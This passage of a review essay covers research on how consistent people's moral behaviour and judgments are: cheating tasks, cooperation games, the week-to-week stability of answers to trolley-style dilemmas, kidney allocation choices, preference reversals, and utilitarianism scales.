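The largest direct test of whether dishonesty carries over between similar situations is *Cheat, cheat, repeat* (Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues, 2025). It measured dishonesty three times, up to three years apart, in a varied sample of 1,916 people. The three tasks were a "mind game", a coin toss and a lottery. In each, participants could gain by falsely reporting a lucky result, and nobody could prove that they had lied. The rewards varied in size, and were money in some cases and escape from tedious work in others.

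In one of the tasks, described in VICE's *Study Says People Who Cheat Once Are Probably Going To Cheat Again*, participants wrote down a number from one to eight, saw a random number in the same range on a screen, and said whether the two matched. They earned two euros for answering "yes" and nothing for answering "no".

No one can tell which individual "yes" is a lie, but the number of lies shows up in the total. Let *p* be the chance of really winning, *q* the share of people who claim a win, and *d* the share who would claim one whatever happened. Honest people claim a win only when they get one, so *q* = *d* + (1 − *d*)*p*, and therefore

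*d* = (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

If 65% of people claim to have won a fair coin toss, *d* is (0.65 − 0.50)/0.50, or 30%.

To see whether the same people cheat twice, we can look at how many claim to have won both times. Suppose that a share *d* would cheat on each of two tasks with the same odds, and let *b* be the share who would cheat on both. Cheats on both tasks always claim two wins. Those who cheat on only one need luck on the other, and honest people need luck twice. If *q*₂ is the share claiming two wins, these groups add up to

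*q*₂ = *b* + 2(*d* − *b*)*p* + (1 − 2*d* + *b*)*p*²

The only unknown is *b*. In the following invented example, 1,000 people do the same task twice, and 30% would cheat each time.

| Task | Claim a win each time | Claim both wins if cheating is unrelated | Claim both wins if the same people cheat | Correlation between claims if the same people cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss, chance of winning 1/2 | 650 | 423 | 475 | 0.23 |
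| Matching numbers, chance of winning 1/8 | 388 | 150 | 311 | 0.68 |

In the coin toss, the two claims correlate at only 0.23 even though exactly the same people cheat both times, because honest winners make the same claim as cheats and luck decides which honest people win each toss. Someone who saw only this correlation, which is close to Hartshorne and May's 0.20, might conclude that dishonesty was inconsistent. This doesn't show that Hartshorne and May missed a trait of honesty, because in tests such as the copied exam papers they could see which children had cheated.

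Estimating consistency this way requires a large sample. With coin tosses, an error of one percentage point in the share of people claiming two wins changes the estimate of *b* by four points. The calculation also assumes that people willing to cheat always claim a win, that honest people never deny winning, and that luck on one task is unrelated to luck on the next. Thielmann and colleagues developed a statistical model to estimate consistency from their participants' answers.

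### How consistent was the cheating?

In all three tasks, significantly more people claimed a win than would have if everyone had reported honestly. Thielmann and colleagues found strong consistency "in most cases", meaning that people who cheated in one task were usually much more likely to cheat in another. This consistency was not a result of aggregation, and it held across two kinds of reward, money and avoiding a tedious task. Someone who badly needs two euros might cheat for money but not to avoid the task, so the consistency suggests something more general than a need for cash.

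People can be consistent in this way and still follow if-then patterns. Hilbig and Thielmann suggested in 2017 that some people lie more as the payoff rises, some lie less, and some are unaffected. If so, changing the size of a reward would change who lies as well as how many people do.

Two personality measures were related both to dishonesty and to how consistent it was. Honesty-Humility is one of six dimensions in HEXACO, a widely used personality model, and people who score low on it tend to be unfair, corruptible and stingy. The Dark Factor is a readiness to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense, which traits such as narcissism and psychopathy have in common. According to the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?* (2025), people high in Honesty-Humility were far less likely to lie repeatedly. Participants described their personalities in a questionnaire, so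 the measure does not depend on winning or losing a game.

Other experiments have not found the same link. In *How often do you cheat?*, some participants were honest in every task and others were dishonest in every task, but honest and dishonest participants did not differ in Honesty-Humility. The researchers suggest that people may have described themselves too favourably. In *Memory‐Based Deception Detection*, 75% of participants cheated, and cheats and fair players again did not differ in Honesty-Humility. When most people cheat, cheating may reveal little about how they differ. Thielmann and colleagues' large sample gave them a better chance of finding a modest relation, but a questionnaire score does not reliably identify cheats in a single experiment.

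VICE goes much too far when it infers that someone willing to jump a supermarket queue would also be willing to trade on inside information. Thielmann and colleagues tested neither behaviour. Their tasks had small rewards and no risk of exposure, whereas insider trading has large rewards and a risk of prison.

### Dishonesty in different areas of life

People might be consistently dishonest in one area of life, such as studying, but not in others. In *The role of personality traits and moral disengagement in academic dishonesty*, university students who scored higher on exam cheating, plagiarism or falsification also tended to score higher on the other two, with correlations of 0.44 or 0.45. These correlations are more than twice Hartshorne and May's, but the comparison exaggerates the students' consistency, because questionnaire scores can combine many occasions and also reflect how people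 like to describe themselves. To show that dishonesty clusters by area, researchers would need to measure it in the same way in several areas and find lower correlations between areas than within them.

Even these three kinds of academic dishonesty may have different causes. One study in the review *The Dark Tetrad and academic dishonesty* found that Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for gain, was strongly related to exam cheating, with coefficients of 0.65 for men and 0.69 for women. It was more weakly related to plagiarism (0.19 and 0.21), for which psychopathy was the stronger predictor (0.41 and 0.26). If different traits lead people to cheat in exams and to plagiarise, academic dishonesty is not a single disposition.

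Cheating in the laboratory predicts some misconduct elsewhere. *Laboratory Measure of Cheating Predicts School Misconduct* (Cohn and Maréchal, 2018) found that it predicted misbehaviour at school, and Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2018) found that it predicted fare-dodging on public transport. Both kinds of misconduct involve breaking a rule for one's own benefit, but otherwise have little in common with falsely reporting a lucky number to a researcher. These findings count against the view that dishonesty is entirely specific to one area of life.

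Keller and Kiss (2024) were more sceptical about adolescents. They found no consistent relation between dishonesty and any of eight characteristics, including school grades, cognitive ability, patience, altruism and gender. They concluded that adolescent dishonesty is more spontaneous than people had thought and probably depends on the situation. But the lack of a relation doesn't show that dishonesty is spontaneous, because a student could cheat at every opportunity for years for reasons unrelated to grades or gender. Researchers have to observe the same students more than once to find out whether their dishonesty is consistent.

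### Generosity and cooperation in economic games

Economists study cooperation using games in which participants divide real money. In a dictator game, one person decides how much to give a stranger, who has no say. In a public goods game, group members can pay into a common pot, which the experimenter increases and shares equally among them. Everyone gains if all contribute, but each person does better by keeping their own money. In a trust game, one person sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the recipient decides how much to return. In all three games, a person can give up money to benefit someone else.

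In *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable*, Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) compared the decisions of more than 1,400 people in cooperation games. People who cooperated more in one game also tended to cooperate more in the others, and in tasks outside the games that required effort rather than money. Decisions in different games correlated about as strongly as decisions made an average of 124 days apart.

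Willingness to cooperate was unrelated to willingness to punish people who broke norms of fairness, although punishing also cost the participants money. If the shared structure were "paying to uphold cooperation", the two should have been correlated. "Paying to benefit someone else" fits the results better because it doesn't require that correlation, but many descriptions can be made to fit once the results are known.

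People's choices in games predict their choices in other games better than their conduct outside the laboratory. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019), in *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, found that choices in several games poorly explained both people's social behaviour in the field and their reports of past behaviour. Someone dividing an experimenter's money knows exactly what each option costs and who will benefit, while someone stopped in the street by a charity collector may be in a hurry, short of cash or suspicious of the charity.

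### Is shared structure the reason?

If researchers call two situations similar because people behave the same way in both, finding consistent behaviour in similar situations is unsurprising. Mischel comes close to this circularity when he writes that people should behave the same way only in situations that are "functionally equivalent in meaning". The camp study avoids it. Before the main analysis, researchers asked children and staff to describe particular campers and noted the circumstances they mentioned, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". Two features emerged from these descriptions: whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant, and whether the other person was a child or an adult. The researchers then selected the five situations to represent combinations of these features.

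Thielmann and colleagues also fixed the structure in advance, by choosing tasks in which participants could gain by lying and the lie could not incriminate them. In the Max Planck Society's account, Thielmann explains that earlier researchers had compared dishonesty across very different situations, and that structurally similar ones give a less distorted picture. This is a reasonable way to measure consistency, but it doesn't test whether the similarity produced it, because the same participants did not also face dissimilar temptations. The comparison is instead with earlier studies, which differed in many other ways. Hartshorne and May's participants, for example, were schoolchildren in the 1920s who risked being caught.

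The tasks also resembled each other in ways unrelated to morality. In each, participants compared a private outcome with a winning one and reported the result to researchers. Some people may think it acceptable to cheat in a study, or assume that researchers expect it, but be honest with their employers and friends. They would cheat consistently in all three tasks without being dishonest in general. The studies of schools and public transport make this unlikely to explain all of the consistency, but it could explain part of it. In *The Truth About Lies*, Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig combined 565 experiments and found that different procedures lead to partly different conclusions about dishonesty, even though they all offer a reward for lying.

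Cheating once may also make people more likely to cheat again. Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, report six experiments in which repeated cheating could turn into continuous cheating. Such a carryover effect could make two people who began with the same disposition look like an honest person and a habitual liar. It more plausibly explains consistent behaviour across tasks done in one sitting than across tasks up to three years apart, though a lasting habit could explain the latter too.

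Researchers can separate procedure from moral features by keeping the procedure the same and changing who gains from a lie. *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness* used a task in which a false report could either increase the participant's own payment at another person's expense or make the two payments equal. Some people high in Honesty-Humility, who would be expected to report truthfully, misreported their results to make the payments equal. In one sample, they even appeared to deny having obtained the result that would have paid them most. This apparent denial did not replicate in a second sample, and the researchers call their conclusions preliminary. Still, a model that treats every false report as selfish would misclassify these participants, who may have been consistently fair in a task where fairness required lying.

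## Do people give the same answer when the same dilemma is put to them again?

A person's answer to one dilemma can fail to predict their answer to another because they see a moral difference between the two cases, or because their answers vary from day to day. If someone refuses to push the man off the footbridge on Monday but would push him on Friday, their first answer doesn't reliably predict their second, and their answer to a different dilemma is unlikely to be a better guide. The stability of people's answers over time therefore limits how well anyone can predict a single answer. To find that limit, researchers have to put the same case to the same people more than once, which few studies of moral judgment do.

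### Six dilemmas, a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, the same six sacrificial dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart. They changed the characters' names so that participants would be less likely to remember the stories. Participants rated whether the character should carry out the sacrifice, from 1 (definitely should) to 7 (definitely should not), with 4 meaning "neither".

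| Dilemma | The sacrifice | Correlation between the two ratings | Changed their rating | Crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | Make a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers and towards one | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Gas | Flip a switch that sends poison gas to one worker instead of five | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Footbridge | Push a large man in front of a runaway railway car | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
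| Transplant | Kill a patient during surgery and use the organs to save five others | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| Expedition | Cut a fellow hostage's throat so that a guard will help the others escape | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Baby | Smother one's own baby so that soldiers don't find the people in hiding | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| Average | | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

On average, 14% of participants switched between "should" and "should not", and another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. The switches averaged 3.6 points on a scale from 1 to 7, so few of them can have been small steps between 3 and 5.

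The transplant case had the fewest reversals but one of the lower correlations, at 0.61. This is probably because most people firmly rejected killing patients for their organs, which left little variation between people and so lowered the correlation. The lower correlation therefore doesn't mean that people were undecided.

Reversals were spread across many participants, not confined to a careless few. Over the six dilemmas, 46% of people never reversed, 33% reversed once, 16% twice and 5% three times or more. If everyone had had the same 14% chance of reversing on each dilemma, the figures would have been about 40%, 40%, 16% and 4%.

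*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), a master's thesis based on the same project, compared sacrificial dilemmas with general statements from a moral questionnaire, such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed". Between 10 and 15% of people reversed their answers to these statements over one year, and between 13 and 20% over two and a half years. Even the rates after two and a half years were hardly higher than those for the dilemmas after a week. Gradual changes in people's values would add up over time, so this suggests that much of the instability is already there within days. The comparison is loose because the questions differ, and people might waver more over sacrificial dilemmas, which are meant to be difficult.

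### Did people change their minds for a reason?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited the participants back for a third round a week later and analysed the answers of 241 of them. Those who had reversed once were more likely to reverse again. If they had changed their minds because of a good argument, they should mostly have kept their new view.

Rehren's thesis gives a more informative figure. For every point that a rating moved between the first two rounds, it moved back by an average of 0.39 points in the third. If each person had a fixed opinion and their ratings varied around it by chance, the figure would be 0.5, because on average half of the change would come from chance variation in the second rating, which wouldn't carry over to the third. If every change had lasted, the figure would be 0. The result is closer to what chance variation would produce, but some people may really have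 changed their minds.

Participants' own accounts support the same conclusion. About 47% had thought about or discussed at least one of the dilemmas outside the study, but only 16% said that this had changed their mind. That 16% accounted for about 17% of the changed ratings, so they changed their ratings about as often as everyone else. People who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking did not change their ratings more often either. People don't always know why they changed an answer, so some may still have changed their ratings for a reason.

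Greater confidence the second time doesn't explain the changes either. It might turn a 5 into a 6, but not a 6 into a 2. Ratings that stayed on the same side of the midpoint also became more extreme only 45% of the time. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did not test whether mood, tiredness or surroundings affected people's answers. They also acknowledge that people may answer an online survey less carefully than they would judge a real case, so real judgments could be more stable.

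### The repeatability limit

The repeatability limit is the highest accuracy that any predictor can reach, given how often people change their own answers. Suppose that someone has a usual answer to a yes-or-no question and gives it with probability *s*, independently each time. Two of their answers differ if one is the usual answer and the other is not, which happens with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*). If 14% of pairs differ, then

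2*s*(1 − *s*) = 0.14, so *s* = (1 + √0.72)/2 ≈ 0.92

Predictions that each person will give their usual answer would therefore be right about 92% of the time, compared with 86% for predictions that they will repeat last week's answer.

This calculation assumes that everyone is equally unstable in every case. At the other extreme, people might choose at random between the two answers in 28% of cases and never waver in the rest. Half of the random answers would change the second time, so 14% of pairs would still differ. The best predictor would be right in all of the 72% of cases that are settled and half of the others, or 86% overall. The limit on accuracy is therefore between 86% and 92%, depending on how the instability is distributed.

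The 11% who moved to or from "neither", the midpoint, would have had to pick a side on a yes-or-no question. If they had picked at random in place of "neither", the share of differing pairs would have risen to about 20%, and the upper figure would have fallen from 92% to about 89%.

The calculated limit also assumes that each participant's answers are independent. If participants remembered their first answer and repeated it, they would look more stable than they were, and the limit would be too high. However, a predictor could beat the limit if it used information about the occasion as well as the person, such as whether the person was tired and therefore likely to answer differently.

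Correlations have a similar limit. If answers to the same dilemma correlate at 0.66 from one week to the next, then answers to two equally stable dilemmas that measured exactly the same disposition would also correlate at only 0.66. Even a perfect measure of that disposition would correlate with answers to a single dilemma at no more than 0.81, the square root of 0.66, which is the same kind of limit that applies to predicting a single act. Helzer and colleagues had earlier found a correlation of 0.66 between people's average answers to five dilemmas, which should be more stable than answers to one.

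### Choosing between kidney patients

It is easier to tell why some choices are less stable than others when the choices are between patients who need a kidney, because researchers can describe every patient by the same few features. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. After exclusions, the analysis covered 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

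The researchers measured response stability, which is how often a participant made their more common choice between the same two patients. Someone who chose the same patient 8 times out of 10 would be 80% stable, and the lowest possible score is 50%. Stability was at least 99% for pairs that almost everyone agreed on. For controversial pairs, participants departed from their usual choice around 10 to 18% of the time on average.

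In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years and could work longer hours afterwards, but had no dependents, had waited only three years and was obese. The group chose the first patient 53% of the time. Quinlan and Cohen had pointed out that such an even split could occur if everyone answered at random, which can be checked by asking people repeatedly. Random answers would have produced an average stability of about 60%, but the actual average was 86%, so most people had a definite preference and the split came from disagreement between them.

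That 86% is how often people gave their usual answer, so it is already an estimate of the repeatability limit for this pair. It is not comparable with the 86% of people who did not cross the midpoint in the sacrificial dilemmas. Given how much participants varied, two answers by the same person would differ about 20% of the time here, compared with 14% in the sacrificial dilemmas.

Haste does not seem to have caused the instability. On this pair, participants took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. Stability depended more on how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature, then added up the weights to score each patient. In the controversial pairs, choices were more stable when the two patients' scores were further apart (correlation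 0.43).

Some participants may have been indifferent between the patients, in which case they could choose a different one each time and still have stable priorities. This is a problem for anyone trying to learn those priorities, because people's answers are least reliable in close calls, which are the most informative about how a person trades one feature against another.

### Simpler strategies or random variation?

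In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) used a similar design with eight features and up to five sessions. They analysed responses from 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. Their choices were most stable when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

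The researchers also measured model stability. They fitted a statistical model to each participant's 60 choices in a session, then checked how often the models from two sessions selected the same patient across 10,000 random pairs, adjusting for chance agreement. A person's answers can be unstable while their model is stable, for instance if they always give the features the same weights but waver when the patients are nearly equal on those weights.

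Model stability is harder to interpret than response stability, because a model fitted to 60 choices is only an approximation. Boerstler and colleagues checked how much this matters by simulating participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated participant agreed on only 89% of pairs, without adjustment for chance. For real participants, they agreed on 80%, so imperfect fitting could account for more than half of the disagreement. Models of different people agreed on 73% of pairs, only slightly less than models of the same person. This comparison probably understates how consistent people were, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and should have been more accurate.

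Keswani and colleagues divided their participants at the median on both measures, and looked at how each group's decisions changed.

| Answers | Model | People | Change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but began with a more complex strategy |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change in their weights |
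| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features, but the weights shifted |

The two groups with stable answers simplified their strategies. Someone might begin by weighing life expectancy, dependents and waiting time, and end up looking mainly at life expectancy. This could be because they had worked out what they cared about, or because they were tired of reading eight details about every patient. We can't tell which explanation is right from the choices alone, but the answer affects whether the later choices deserve more weight than the earlier ones.

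The evidence about the last group is more ambiguous. Their weights seemed to change a lot, but the measure of change was a running total over the sessions, so it could only go up. Random answers would also make the fitted weights change, even if the person's priorities stayed the same. These participants spent less time on each pair than those with unstable answers and stable models, which is consistent with some of them answering less carefully.

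Better evidence of real change comes from predictions of later choices. Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network on each participant's choices in one session and tested it on the sessions that followed. For the last group, the error rate rose with time in three of four tests. Random variation would worsen the predictions equally in every later session, so a rising error rate suggests that some people's priorities drifted.

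The same group was also the hardest to predict overall. When the researchers trained a separate network on a sample of each person's choices from all sessions, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for people with stable answers and stable models. They also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's choices together. Its gap was 5 points, but it made more errors than the individual networks in all four groups. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because people who often depart from their usual answer have a lower repeatability limit.

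### Asking about the same acts in a different way

Researchers can also keep the acts the same and change the form of the question. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) found that this could reverse which of two acts people considered morally better. The two acts were killing someone directly and violently to save many people, and killing someone indirectly, through some intervening mechanism, to save a few.

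A poster about the same project, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2023), gives figures for 100 lives against 5. When separate groups rated the two acts, they rated the direct killing clearly worse, with an average of 0.13 against 1.32 for the indirect killing. When people saw both acts side by side, the averages were 0.59 for the direct killing and 0.50 for the indirect killing. The order reversed, but the more striking change is that the difference almost disappeared. This is probably because people find it hard to judge how much 100 lives should count without a smaller number to compare it with. Seeing the switch and footbridge cases together also changes judgments. Barak Corren (2016) found that people who considered both tended to favour acting in both or in neither.

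The contrast between choosing and "matching" was larger. In a matching task, participants fill in a missing number to make the two acts equally right. For example, if someone answers that killing directly to save 30 people would be as right as killing indirectly to save 5, this implies that killing directly to save 100 would be better than killing indirectly to save 5. Participants' matching answers favoured the direct killing in 92% of the pairs, but when they chose between the acts, they favoured it in only 60%.

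Landy and colleagues then gave 134 students both kinds of task, about two weeks apart. The students favoured the direct killing in 86% of pairs when matching and in 53% when choosing or rating. Random changes of mind would have gone in both directions and largely cancelled out, so they cannot explain a difference of 33 percentage points.

Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, found the same pattern when people compared funding for two cancer treatments, one that saved more patients and another that spared patients a painful or unpleasant symptom. Participants favoured the treatment that saved more lives in 85% of pairs when matching, but in 60% when choosing or rating. The researchers excluded 102 of the 251 participants for failing a comprehension check, but the reversal also appeared when the same people did both tasks two weeks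 apart.

The usual explanation is that matching draws attention to numbers, while choosing draws attention to whatever is most vivid, such as the violence of the killing. The matching task may also fail to capture some people's views. Someone who thinks no number of lives could make the direct killing as right as the indirect one has no obvious number to write down, and any number up to 100 would count as favouring the direct killing.

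Averaging repeated answers to the same question reduces random variation, but it does not remove differences between question formats. A model could predict someone's choices as accurately as the repeatability limit allows and still mispredict how many lives that person would say justify the killing.

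## Does a person's judgment in one dilemma predict the judgment in another?

A person's answer to a dilemma predicts fairly well how they will answer the same dilemma a week later. Their answer to a different dilemma is harder to predict, because the two dilemmas may differ in ways that matter only to some people.

### Keeping one's rank when the context changes

Helzer and colleagues ran this test in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017). Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Psychologists call a judgment "utilitarian" when it favours harming one person to save several, whatever the reason for the judgment.

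In the first study, 122 adults answered five sacrificial dilemmas with yes or no, in two sessions at least eight days apart. Their average answers in the two sessions correlated at 0.66, which is good evidence of stability over time but little evidence about whether preferences carry over from one dilemma to another. The averages would correlate at 0.66 even if answers to different dilemmas were unrelated, as long as answers to each dilemma correlated at 0.66 across sessions. The sum of five standardized answers would then have a variance of 5 in each session, and the two sums would have a covariance of 5 × 0.66. If answers to the same dilemma correlated at only 0.5 across sessions, a correlation of about 0.12 between different dilemmas would be enough to produce the same result.

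The other two studies are more informative. Samples of 130 and 327 adults each made 32 moral judgments across eight contexts known to make people's answers more or less utilitarian. Participants who were more utilitarian than others in one context tended to be so in the rest. This resembles the invented case of Maria, Tom, Aisha and Piotr, whose ratings all dropped by three points in the footbridge dilemma but stayed in the same order. Helzer and colleagues conclude that people have robust moral principles and adjust how they apply them to suit the details of each case.

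The phrase "near-perfect consistency", however, describes aggregated decisions, not single judgments. The Spearman-Brown formula shows how much more consistent aggregates can be. The table below splits 32 judgments into two sets of 16 and assumes that any two judgments by the same person correlate equally. The correlations in the first column are illustrative, not results from the study.

| Two single judgments | Two averages of 16 judgments | An average of 16 and one new judgment | Chance that two people keep their order on the new judgment |
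|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 63% |
| 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 74% |

Even in the last row, where the averages are almost perfectly consistent, the person who was more utilitarian of two over 16 judgments would be the less utilitarian one on the next judgment a quarter of the time.

Context can also affect some people more than others, which would change how they rank relative to one another. Bartels (2008) found that people's judgments follow moral rules more closely when the context draws attention to broken rules and less closely when it draws attention to costs and benefits, and that this effect depends on the person. Helzer and colleagues' results suggest that these differences in how people respond to context are small compared with the lasting differences between people, at least when every case asks whether to harm someone for a better outcome.

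### The order of cases and the order of people

The average acceptability of a dilemma is much easier to predict than one person's answers. *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* compared the share of people who accepted the sacrifice in each of 18 dilemmas with the shares in an earlier experiment by Greene and colleagues. The two sets of percentages correlated at 0.95, though the levels differed. For example, 40% accepted smothering a crying baby to save a group in hiding, compared with 60% in the earlier experiment.

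Comparisons between countries give a similar result. The trolley cases had the same order of acceptability in all 42 countries studied by Awad and colleagues, but sacrifice was less acceptable overall in Eastern countries than in Western ones. In *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, Jiang and Harvey (2025) gave the switch and footbridge cases to 94 English people and then to a Chinese sample. Both groups were more willing to flip the switch than to push someone. Neither group's answers depended on whether the train would kill people or injure them severely without lasting effects.

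The Chinese participants were less willing than the English ones to flip the switch in particular, so subtracting a fixed number of points from the English answers would not reproduce the Chinese ones. Someone who knows the order of the cases can predict that fewer people in a new country will push than flip the switch, but not how many fewer.

What would a universal order tell us about an individual? Suppose that everyone finds the push at least as hard to accept as the switch, and that people differ only in how much they will accept. Anyone who would push would then also flip the switch, and anyone who refuses to flip the switch would also refuse to push. With Awad and colleagues' averages of 81% and 51%, the answers of 100 people would be as follows:

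| | Accept the push | Refuse the push |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the switch | 51 | 30 |
| Refuse the switch | 0 | 19 |

In this group, knowing a person's answer at the switch lets us predict their answer on the footbridge correctly 70% of the time, compared with 51% without it. All of the improvement comes from the 19 people who refuse both. Among those who accept the switch, 63% also accept the push, so their answer on the footbridge remains quite uncertain. The correlation between the two answers is only 0.49, although nobody departs from the common order. Correlations between yes-or-no answers can therefore be low simply because one case is much easier to accept than the other.

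Real people may not all follow the common order, and the published averages cannot show how many do.

### Two kinds of concern for the greater good

A consistent utilitarian would push the man off the footbridge and would also give a large part of their income to strangers abroad, because utilitarianism counts everyone's well-being equally, including the giver's. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) asked whether ordinary people who accept the first of these demands also tend to accept the second.

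Kahane and colleagues built a questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, to measure instrumental harm and impartial beneficence separately. Instrumental harm is the willingness to harm innocent people when this leads to a better outcome. Impartial beneficence is equal concern for everyone's well-being, whether close relatives or distant strangers. The researchers collected 94 statements from psychological and philosophical writing, and 11 moral philosophers, some utilitarian and some not, commented on them. Then 960 people rated how much they agreed with the 77 remaining statements. The researchers used statistical analyses to find which statements people tended to answer alike, cut the list further, and confirmed the two dimensions in a new sample.

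People's willingness to harm for the greater good was almost unrelated to their impartiality. *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis*, which used the same scale, reports a correlation of 0.14 in the original study and 0.13 in the new one. With a correlation of 0.14, knowing which of two people is more willing to harm for the greater good gives us only about a 54% chance of correctly guessing which is more impartial.

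Impartial beneficence and instrumental harm also correlated in opposite directions with other characteristics. People with more empathic concern, meaning sympathy for others in distress, scored higher on impartial beneficence but lower on instrumental harm, as did people who identified with humanity as a whole or cared about future generations. People with more psychopathic traits, short of a clinical disorder, scored higher on instrumental harm. More religious people scored higher on impartial beneficence.

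*The Mismeasure of Morals* (Bartels and Pizarro, 2011) found that people with antisocial personality traits gave more utilitarian answers to dilemmas, even though such people tend to care less about the welfare of others. In *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, participants who accepted sacrificing one person to save others in both a personal and an impersonal dilemma had less empathic concern than everyone else. Those who refused in both did not have especially high empathic concern. People can therefore be consistent across two dilemmas because they feel little sympathy for the victim, in which case their consistency is no reason to expect them to be generous to strangers.

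Moral philosophers were an exception. Kahane and colleagues found that the two dimensions were closely associated in a sample of academics and graduate students in moral philosophy. Philosophers who have adopted or rejected utilitarianism presumably know that both dimensions are part of the theory, and answer accordingly. An explicit theory may connect judgments that are otherwise almost independent.

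Answers to the trolley dilemma are consistent with this pattern. The COVID-19 study correlated both dimensions with people's willingness to sacrifice one person in an impersonal and a personal version of the dilemma.

| | Impersonal version | Personal version |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental harm | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Impartial beneficence | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Someone's general attitude to harming people for a good cause helps predict their answer to a trolley dilemma, more so when the harm is personal. Impartial concern barely helps, although the sample was so large that even a correlation of 0.10 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

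### Do sacrificial judgments reflect any concern for the greater good?

Paul Conway and colleagues replied in 2018 that they partly do. They argued that the usual way of scoring dilemmas hides this concern because it treats accepting the sacrifice as the exact opposite of caring about the victim. Two people may accept the same number of sacrifices, one because they care a great deal about both the victim and the five others, and the second because they care little about anybody.

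A method called process dissociation separates the two. It uses pairs of dilemmas in which the harm is the same but the benefit changes. In one member of a pair, killing a baby saves many villagers' lives, and in the other it only saves them from hard labour. Let *R*₁ be the share of life-saving harms that a person rejects, and *R*₂ the share of harms with the smaller benefit that they reject. The utilitarian score *U* measures how much the benefit changes the person's answers, and the deontological score *D* measures how often they reject harm when the benefit does not settle the matter. (Deontological theories of ethics hold that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better outcomes.) The formulas are

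*U* = *R*₂ − *R*₁

*D* = *R*₁ / (1 − *U*)

Suppose two people each reject half of the harms that would save lives, but differ on harms that would only prevent hard labour. The first person rejects all of the hard-labour harms, which gives *U* = 0.5 and *D* = 1. The second rejects 60% of them, which gives *U* = 0.1 and *D* = 0.56. The two would look equally utilitarian on ordinary trolley problems, but the first scores much higher on both measures.

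Conway and colleagues found that people who see morality as central to their self-image, and people with strong moral convictions against harm, scored higher on both *U* and *D*. Patil et al. (2021) found a compatible result in eight studies. People who reasoned better, or preferred careful thinking, gave more utilitarian answers but were no less concerned about harm. In *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, Gouiran and Cova (2024) explored another explanation for the link between thinking style and utilitarian answers. Reflective people may be more lenient about morality in general, and so more likely to call any act acceptable, including a sacrifice.

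Kahane and colleagues acknowledge that process dissociation is an advance, but object that *U* does not measure impartiality. Someone can prefer saving five strangers to saving one in an emergency without sacrificing anything or being willing to treat distant people like relatives. Even people who would never give to a foreign charity can prefer to save the five. This objection is right about what the dilemmas can measure, but it does not refute Conway and colleagues' more modest claim. People with high *U* scores do care about the number of lives saved, even if we learn little from this about whom else they would help or what they would sacrifice to do so.

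### The same answer for different reasons

When someone refuses to push the man off the footbridge, process dissociation can't distinguish whether they think killing is wrong or prefer not to get involved. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, describe a case that separates these explanations. The man is about to fall off the bridge by accident, and his body would stop the trolley and save the five. A bystander can grab his arm, which would save him but let the five die. Someone who refused to push because they think people have a duty to protect a person in front of them should grab his arm, while someone who prefers inaction should let him fall.

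Gawronski and Ng review research with the CNI model, which extends this idea to dilemmas based on real events. The letters stand for sensitivity to *consequences*, sensitivity to moral *norms*, and a general preference for *inaction*. Each dilemma comes in four versions. Two involve an act that a norm forbids, such as killing someone, and two involve an act that a norm requires, such as saving someone's life. Within each pair, the act does more good than harm overall in one version and more harm than good in the other.

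In one dilemma, a hospital director is dealing with a contagious virus that has infected a foreign student with an immune deficiency. In two versions, the director can stop the virus from spreading by giving her medication whose side effects will kill her. In the other two, the virus will kill her unless the director takes her out of quarantine and sends her home, which risks spreading it. Within each pair, the virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the other.

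The model describes a person's answers with three numbers between 0 and 1:

1. With probability *C*, the answer follows the consequences, so the person acts if and only if acting does more good than harm.
2. If it does not, then with probability *N* the answer follows the norm, so the person acts if the norm requires the act and does nothing if the norm forbids it.
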